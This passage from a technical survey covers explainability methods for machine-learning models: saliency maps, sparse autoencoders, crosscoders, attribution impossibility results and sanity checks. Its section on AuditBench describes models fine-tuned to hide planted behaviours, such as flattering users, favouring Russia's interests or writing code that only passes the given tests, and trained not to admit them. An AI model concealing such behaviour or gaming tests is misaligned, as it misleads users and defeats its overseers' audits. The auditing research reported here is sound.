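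Some researchers have treated clear saliency maps as evidence of robustness. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) presents them as an additional test that supports its training method. But SmoothGrad produces clearer maps without changing the model, and engineers can also train a model specifically to improve its maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) penalises differences between the maps of original and altered images, and obtains cleaner, more stable maps with little effect on accuracy.

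There is some evidence that saliency maps can help make models more robust. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses them to imitate adversarial changes during training, and reports more robust networks on four image data sets, with larger gains from finer maps. But this result is about a training method, so it gives no reason to trust a model just because its maps look good.

### Transfer from adversarially trained networks

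If robust networks rely on features that people recognise, those features might also be more useful for other tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas et al., 2020) adapted standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to 12 classification tasks. Each entry in the table is the accuracy, in percent, with the best architecture and settings.

| Target task | Last layer only, standard | Last layer only, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
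|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

Robust networks did better after fine-tuning on new tasks, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects.

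The average gain of 5 points with frozen features is less general than it looks, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for more than half of it. The researchers had to enlarge the tiny CIFAR images to ImageNet's size, and a network that has learnt to ignore fine detail may simply be better suited to enlarged images. In line with this, the best level of robustness was about ten times lower for most other data sets, and the differences between data sets largely disappeared when the researchers first shrank all the images to CIFAR's size. With full fine-tuning, the average gain is under 1 point.

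Salman and colleagues do not establish why adversarially trained networks transfer better. Training a network to ignore small input changes could produce both readable gradients and better transfer, without either causing the other. An engineer choosing a source model can consider an adversarially trained one, but should compare candidates by their accuracy on the target task, not by their explanation maps.

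### Whether explanations stay faithful

Explanations used for monitoring must also stay faithful on new data, or a fault in the explanation method could look like a change in the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this for text classifiers in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022), using five attribution methods. One of their measures was how far the prediction fell when they removed the highest-ranked words. Surprisingly, explanations often scored higher on text from a new domain than on familiar text.

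The researchers consider these higher scores misleading and recommend comparing them with the effect of removing random words. Suppose that removing the explanation's top words lowers the predicted probability by 0.4 on familiar text and 0.5 on new text, while removing random words lowers it by 0.1 and 0.4. The score is higher on new text because the model is more fragile there, but the explanation's advantage over chance has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1.

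*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied a detector of unusual card transactions over four consecutive periods. The distributions of between 54% and 70% of the features changed, while tests found no change in how the features relate to fraud. To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features of a transaction with typical values and recorded the change in the detector's score. Explanations from the old detector still identified features that mattered to a retrained one, but they were less faithful than new explanations, by about the same amount in each period.

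The random comparison matters here too, because replacing almost any features with typical values makes a transaction look less unusual. Whatever that comparison shows, engineers should generate new explanations whenever they retrain a model. They should also recompute the reference SHAP values for the explanation-shift monitor, since the old ones describe a model no longer in use.

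## Inspecting the internal features of language models

Researchers have studied sparse autoencoders mostly in language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a long list of activations for every token. Many units respond to several unrelated things, as they can in image networks, but each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary ideally stands for one concept. If this worked reliably, an engineer could see which concepts an adapted model uses and switch off the wrong ones.

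### Training a dictionary and naming its features

The encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

There are many more features than activations, and σ sets negative strengths to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise double a direction's length and halve its strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a version that instead multiplies each strength by the length of its direction.

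The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose x contains a single feature with strength a. The autoencoder then assigns it the strength z that minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.8, a strength of 1 becomes 0.6, and any feature weaker than 0.4 disappears. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one for OpenAI's GPT-4o that has 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each token.

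Training for sparsity does not always produce features that match the concepts people want. In the earlier network, n₁ = a₁ + a₂ and n₂ = a₁ − a₂, where a₁ is the horse's shape and a₂ is the tag, so a tagged horse has the activations (2, 0). If the autoencoder has one direction for the shape and one for the tag, it uses two features of strength 1.41, a total of 2.83. If it has a separate direction for "tagged horse", it uses one feature of strength 2. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the second because its total is lower. The shape feature then stays off whenever there is a tag, which researchers call feature absorption.

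The features in a trained dictionary have no names, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. These labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

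### Classifiers built on features

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features make better inputs for a classifier than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. They compared this with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

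An engineer would normally try several classifiers and keep the one that does best on validation data. The researchers simulated this process with and without feature-based classifiers as options. With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based classifier did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC. Including them also gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or the classes were very unequal in size. For data with wrong labels, the researchers instead compared one classifier of each kind directly, and again found no advantage from using the features.

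An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) reported a slight advantage for features. Its classifier combined features from all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they also combined tokens, features outperformed raw activations on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they improved how the raw-activation classifiers combined tokens, which means that much of the apparent advantage came from a weak comparison.

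Distribution shift is the more important test for reuse. The researchers trained classifiers on ordinary data for eight tasks, then tested them on altered examples. Three tasks switched to another language, two used harder versions of standard language tests, and three changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations generally held up better than the feature-based classifier.

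One possible reason was that some of the features were shortcuts. For three of the tasks, the researchers asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance from the features' labels, then removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift. For the third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, which makes sense only if the AUC fell.

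Another failure occurred in the "living room" task, where the best feature's AUC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", looks relevant, so an engineer who read it would keep the feature and have no reason to expect the failure.

Features helped the researchers find faults in data. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the last characters and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An engineer would want to know about this shortcut. But the researchers made the same discovery with logistic regression, by applying it to 2.8 million other tokens and looking at where it responded most.

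### Making features more robust

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) suspect that absorption and poor performance under shift have a common cause. When two things often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning a feature for the combination. During training, their method randomly replaces 30% of the tokens with "...", which breaks up such combinations.

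On the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, masking improved the average AUC by 1.48% for a small model, Pythia-160M, and by 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but classifiers on raw activations still did better. These results are for dictionaries with 20 active features per token. With 80 or 160 active features on Gemma, masking slightly worsened the absorption score, so an engineer can't assume that masking helps at every setting.

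In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) adjust an existing dictionary of features to new data. They argue that a shift in the data rotates the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Suppose a feature with strength 1 and direction (1, 0) is used to reconstruct a new activation, (0.8, 0.6). The squared reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Changing the feature's direction to (0.8, 0.6) removes the error without changing its strength.

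The method first rotates the whole dictionary towards the main directions of the new activations, then refits the individual directions. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes half a second for GPT-2, compared with about 39 minutes for retraining. The faithfulness score measures how far the model's output falls when the 32 most important features are removed. On financial filings, it rose from 0.667 to 0.809 for GPT-2, slightly above the 0.797 from retraining. For the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts designed to cause false answers, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

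This improves the explanation but cannot improve a classifier that uses the feature strengths, because the method leaves the encoder unchanged and the "living room" feature would still not respond to French text.

### Deleting features by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that sparse autoencoders can remove a shortcut, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies from the Bias in Bios data set. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Several of the repairs for image models could not be used because there were no male nurses or female professors to balance the groups.

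Their method, SHIFT, begins by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier's loss m. Setting a feature from strength z to 0 changes the loss by approximately

−z · ∂m/∂z

This is gradient times input with the sign reversed. The researchers used a more accurate version based on integrated gradients and found 67 features that mattered. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession. One promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set these 55 features to zero and, in an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

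The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the gender that was paired with that profession in training, so 50 means no dependence on gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
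| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with further training comes close to a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. The concept bottleneck, which uses only how closely a text matches a list of named concepts, also needs no balanced data but does worse. Autoencoder features were essential because the researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons. Even when they used balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy on the worst group reached only 41.5%.

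The experiment favoured the method in other ways. The language model, Pythia-70M, is tiny by current standards, and a person can inspect 67 features in an afternoon. Gender is easy to recognise in a list of words, and the researchers had built the data set around it. SHIFT doesn't require the engineer to know the shortcut in advance, but this experiment doesn't show how well people would recognise a subtler one. The autoencoders also left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and an engineer inspecting the features would miss a shortcut hidden in that part.

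### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

An engineer can also block an unwanted concept while the model learns a new task. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this method, called concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. The engineer identifies directions that represent the concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and removes them from the activations during training.

The horse model shows why this should be done early. Suppose a new last layer starts with both weights at zero and trains on tagged horses and untagged cats. Both weights receive the same updates because a₁ equals a₂ in every picture, so the model learns f = w(a₁ + a₂). A tagged cat then scores the same as an untagged horse. If the engineer sets a₂ to zero during training, its weight receives no updates and the model learns f = wa₁. The engineer can stop removing a₂ after training, because its weight is still zero.

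But an inherited weight on a₂ would remain, as it does when the target pictures have no tags, and the shortcut would return once the engineer stopped removing a₂. Ablating a concept during fine-tuning therefore prevents a model from learning to use it but doesn't necessarily undo what the model learnt before. For an inherited shortcut, the engineer should keep the feature switched off when the model is in use, as SHIFT does. In a deep network, other features may carry the same information, so the engineer still needs to test the model on examples where the shortcut fails.

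### Using an old dictionary on an adapted model

Training a sparse autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of computation, so engineers want to keep using it after fine-tuning the model. The usual test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that autoencoders trained on a base model did almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as those trained on that version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) measured an added loss of 0.863 on the base version of Gemma-2-2B and 0.886 on the chat version.

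The difference is small, but the loss was already large on the base model. In the usual units (nats), an added loss of 0.863 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 42% of its previous value. Transfer also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights. It failed for an earlier Gemma model whose weights had changed by an unusually large amount.

A low average loss also doesn't show that the old dictionary covers the features that fine-tuning added. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of old features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An engineer who wants to know what fine-tuning added needs to see those new features, but the old dictionary could miss them without raising the average loss much.

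Dictionaries may transfer between models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear map with a constant term between two models' activations and uses it to transfer an autoencoder's weights from one to the other. Training the autoencoder on the smaller model first saves computation.

### Comparing two models with a shared dictionary

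A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that trains on two models at once. Each feature j has one strength fⱼ for a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

x_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ_base

x_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ_chat

(The formulas leave out constant terms.) If fine-tuning created a concept, its direction in the base model should have length zero. Researchers therefore look for features with a score near 1 on

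Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed two ways in which the usual sparsity penalty makes concepts from the base model look new to the chat model.

The first is the shrinkage described above. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, with fⱼ fixed at 1 and λ = 0.8. The penalty shortens the chat direction to 0.6 and the base direction to 0. The score is therefore 1, the same as for a concept that exists only in the chat model.

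The second problem occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. With directions of length 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for either one shared feature or two separate ones, so it does not favor the shared feature. Keeping only the most active features, as a BatchTopK crosscoder does, reduces both problems because it does not directly penalize length and because a split concept takes up two of the limited places for active features.

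To detect false differences, Minder and colleagues calculate the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations, then divide the base value by the chat value. The ratio is 0.3 in the shrinkage example, compared with 0 for a concept that is absent from the base model. They applied variants of this ratio to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features classed as chat-only in the ordinary crosscoder were not specific to the chat model, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder were. The chat-specific features in the BatchTopK crosscoder included some for false statements by the user and for several kinds of harmful request.

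The researchers also tested whether the features explain the chat model's behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With all the features added, the gap between the outputs shrank by 78% near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference than its features did. An engineer can use a crosscoder to find changes worth testing, but can't conclude from its list of features that fine-tuning changed nothing else. The method also can't tell a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

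### Audits of planted behaviours

To compare inspection tools, researchers need models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learnt the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using two methods of different strength.

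Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the target, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a further language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these three tools needs access to the target's activations.

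The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit for any type of model. Together, the five tools that used activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by about 4 points, probably because misleading results distracted the investigator from useful questions.

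The autoencoder helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder's features, which pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. But two of the tools that generate prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

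Sometimes the features contained a clue that the investigator failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might do better. The tool also used a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, not one trained on the altered models. It looked at only one layer on 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in a particular context.

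AuditBench gives the investigator only the altered model, whereas an engineer who adapts a model usually has the original as well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning than by prompting. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually in ordinary training.

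## What an explanation can and cannot establish

The attribution map of the untagged horse was correct but did not reveal the problem with tagged cats. Several mathematical results limit how far a better attribution method or more explanations can close such gaps.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input x and its average output over the baseline inputs X′:

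Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Under a linear method, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For a model of this additive kind, the two together give

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(X′ⱼ)]

The attribution depends only on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline. The function can have any slope at the input without affecting either number.

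For a single feature with baseline 0 and input 1, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature's attribution is 1 in both cases.

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

At the input, f rises with slope 1 and g falls with slope −1. If f and g were credit scores, an applicant who wanted a higher score should increase x under f and decrease it under g.

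Suppose an engineer uses a rule to decide from the attribution alone whether the output is rising. The attribution is 1 for both models, so the rule must answer "rising" with the same probability q for each. It is right about f with probability q and right about g with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so every rule has an average accuracy of 50% over the two models, the same as a coin flip that ignores the attribution.

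The theorem extends this argument to every complete and linear method, and to tasks such as identifying spurious features or advising people how to change a decision. It assumes a moderately rich class of models. For the argument above, the class must contain models that behave in opposite ways near the input but differ enough elsewhere to have the same attribution. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but straight lines don't because the slope at one point fixes the slope everywhere.

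The same thing can hide a shortcut. Let a₂ measure how dark the copyright tag is, from 0 to 1, and let the horse score be

f = 2a₁ + 12a₂(1 − a₂)

With a blank baseline, a fully dark tag gets an attribution of 0, because the second term is 0 both when the tag is absent and when it is fully dark. But a half-faded tag adds 3 points, which is enough to change the prediction from cat to horse.

This worst-case result shows that such models exist, not that a particular trained network is one of them. In the planted-shortcut experiments, integrated gradients did highlight visible tags. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does distinguish f from g. But the gradient is reliable only close to the input. Extending g's slope of −1 back to x = 0.5 gives a predicted score of 1.5, while the true score is 1.

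### How much an explanation narrows down the model

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative, given what the recipient already knows. Let F be the class of functions that the model could be. The prediction at x₀ rules out the functions in F that give a different prediction there. The explanation then rules out those that would have had a different explanation at x₀. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions form a strictly less complex set than the set left by the prediction alone.

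They measure complexity by how well a set can fit random labels. With n random inputs xᵢ and labels σᵢ that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity is

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where "sup" is the best fit that any function in the set can approach.

For example, let inputs be spread evenly between −1 and 1, with x₀ = 0, f(0) = 0 and n = 1. Suppose the recipient knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. After the prediction at x₀, the possible functions are f(x) = wx, with w between −1 and 1. Their best fit to a random label at x₁ is |x₁|, which averages 0.5, so the complexity is 0.5. A gradient explanation reveals w, which leaves one function and reduces the complexity to 0.

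Now suppose the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable and has values between −1 and 1. The complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation. A function can have the required value and gradient at 0, depart from that slope within a tiny distance, and reach whatever label is needed at x₁. The explanation rules out every function with a different gradient at 0, but the remaining functions can still take any allowed value at other points. Knowing that the model fits its training data doesn't help, because that fixes its values at only a finite number of points. More explanations of the same kind don't help either. Günther and colleagues note that a collection of uninformative explanations is itself uninformative, which makes it hard to build a global claim from local explanations.

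SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses the model's behaviour over a large part of the input space. SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can put each of several other points in a tiny region that contains none of those inputs and give it an arbitrary output, with almost no effect on the average.

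Some extra facts about a model make its explanations informative again. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth if the complexity measure uses enough random points. Gradients are informative if there are limits on both their size and how fast they change, but a limit on size alone is not enough.

The developer can also supply such a fact with the explanation. A locally stable explanation comes with a radius r and a rate δ, and within distance r of the input, the explanation changes by at most δ times the distance between any two points. For g at x = 1, the gradient is −1 and δ is 4. A step of length s can therefore miss the straight-line prediction by at most

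δs²/2

At x = 1.1, the prediction is 0.9 and the error is at most 0.02, so the score lies between 0.88 and 0.92. The recipient therefore knows that increasing x to 1.1 lowers the score, which they could not have inferred from the attribution of 1. For a step of 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.5, and there is no guarantee beyond the radius.

Some other kinds of explanation include a guarantee. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". It is informative for any class of trees if every input that satisfies the rule gets the same answer. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different answer. It is informative if it is the closest such input to the original, because every closer input must then get the original answer. Practical algorithms usually find a nearby input without proving that it is the closest.

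A model that is simple in this sense can still be accurate, and Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature. The gradients of a low-curvature network change slowly by construction. This weakens the common criticism, made by Leonelli (2026) in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, that unstable explanations are an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one.

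The positive results are weaker than they may sound, because any strict fall in complexity counts as informative, however small. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation provides to later work. An engineer therefore can't tell from the definition whether an informative explanation is informative enough to act on.

A recipient outside the company also has to trust the developer's guarantee. Anyone who controls a model can make its explanations look harmless. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues against relying on such explanations when provider and recipient have opposing interests. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who collects decisions and their explanations and checks whether they are consistent, and proves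 bounds on the number of queries this takes.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

The theorems assume exact explanations of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps change when the model does, which is a more basic requirement.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. A second test trained a network on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy, which it could reach only by memorising the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although this network had learnt nothing general about digits.

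An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map that follows the outline of a bird can therefore look convincing whatever the network computes. This may also be why guided backpropagation did so well at finding planted tags but raised the most false alarms on clean models, because it tends to highlight visible structure regardless of the model.

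After weight randomisation, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked like the original picture, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. A four-pixel picture with values (1, 1, 0, 0) shows how this happens. With weights (2, 3, 1, 4), gradient times input gives (2, 3, 0, 0). With random weights (−1, 2, −3, 1), it gives (−1, 2, 0, 0). The blank pixels get zero attribution under any weights, so the two maps have the same outline.

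Researchers soon disputed what the parameter test measures. Some showed that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and others showed that results depend on the choice of task. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, then found that the test's ranking of methods conflicts with that of another common test, which measures how the prediction changes when parts of the image are covered. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the three gradient methods on this second test but do worse than them under randomisation.

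One reason is that the parameter test favours noisy maps. Structural similarity, a usual measure for comparing maps A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch of the image, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is 0. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is 0.005, almost the best possible score for a pair of maps that contain no information. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

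Another reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to grass, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, can also give similar outputs when that layer is randomised. A faithful map should then change very little.

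Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good method should respond to the model's parameters. The test seems most useful as a warning. A map that stays the same while the model's behaviour changes completely is no use for debugging, but a large change in the map may only be noise. People easily read more into the test than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomised a new image model's parameters, found that the maps changed, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

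### Disagreement about one prediction

For g at x = 1, gradient times input is −1 and integrated gradients with baseline 0 is 1. Both are correct despite their opposite signs, because the gradient measures how g responds to a small change in x, while integrated gradients measures the total change in g from x = 0 to x = 1.

Most attribution methods differ in the neighbourhood of the input over which they approximate the model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that no method is best in every neighbourhood. Counting how many methods agree is therefore a poor way to settle a disagreement. An engineer should decide which changes to the input matter, then choose a method whose neighbourhood contains them.

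Explanations can also disagree for two models that make identical predictions. Suppose two features always have equal values in real data. The models 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ then give the same output on every real input, but at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, their SHAP values are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The random starting weights alone may determine which model an engineer gets.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In this example, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable under retraining. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the order undecided. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. Here the average is (2, 2), which sensibly reflects what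 the data support but describes neither model. They checked their proofs by computer, but that can't establish how well the definitions fit practical cases, and the work is a recent preprint.

### Explanations that follow the output

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that some methods rationalise a prediction by picking out features that correlate with the output but did not produce it. They call this explanatory inversion and measure it with the score

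IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when someone alters that feature. F is meant to measure faithfulness and is high when removing the features with large attributions changes the output most. With R = 0.6 and F = 0.8, the score is 0.45, where 0 is ideal.

To provoke inversion, Tan and colleagues added a feature that correlates with the output only after training. In one experiment, they put a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class. Several of the four methods they tested (integrated gradients, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME) then assigned importance to the pixel. They also proposed a repair that alters each feature slightly, without changing the prediction, and checks whether the attributions stay stable. It reduced inversion on their artificial data by an average of 1.8%.

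The score may not measure what it should. Occlusion covers a pixel and assigns it the resulting change in output. If the network ignored the bright pixel, covering it would change nothing and its attribution would be 0. Any other value means the network responds to the pixel, even though it never learnt to rely on it, so the pixel belongs in the explanation.

R has a similar problem. In the model f = 2a₁, changing a₁ alters the output and its gradient-times-input attribution by the same amount, so R is 1 and the inversion score is at least 0.71, even though the explanation is perfect. The paper also says at one point that a higher R means less inversion, which contradicts its formula. The worry about rationalised predictions is reasonable, but this score is not good evidence of how common they are.

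### Testing the model directly

An engineer can answer many of these questions by running the model instead. Two evaluations, g(1) = 1 and g(1.1) = 0.88, show that increasing x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues argue more generally that once an engineer has defined the task precisely, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many complex attribution methods.

Direct tests also have error rates that can be calculated. To check whether the model relies on the copyright tag, an engineer could paste it onto 300 randomly chosen untagged pictures. If the tag changes the model's answer on at least 1% of such pictures, the chance that all 300 answers stay the same is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An attribution map of a single picture gives no such bound. For a suspected internal feature, the equivalent test is ablation, switching the feature off and measuring what changes.

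These tests have their own difficulties. A pasted tag may leave a visible edge, and the model may respond to that instead of the tag. Covering part of a picture creates an image unlike any in the training data. Switching off one feature may have no effect if others carry the same information. Testing combinations of features soon becomes impractical, because 20 suspected features can be combined in more than a million ways.

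An engineer has to suspect the tag before testing for it. Explanations can help raise that suspicion, as they did with the aeroplane padding and the side markers on chest X-rays. None of the impossibility results rules out this use, because the explanation only has to suggest an experiment. The engineer loses the time for one test if the suggested feature is harmless, but may never test for a real shortcut that the explanation leaves out. Engineers should therefore also look for suspects in other sources, such as records of which hospital or camera each picture came from.

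## Explanations as evidence in an assurance case

Engineers who have tested a model still have to convince other people, such as a hospital's managers or a regulator, that it is safe to use. Many industries expect them to do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is also called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and the argument gives the reason this evidence supports the claim.

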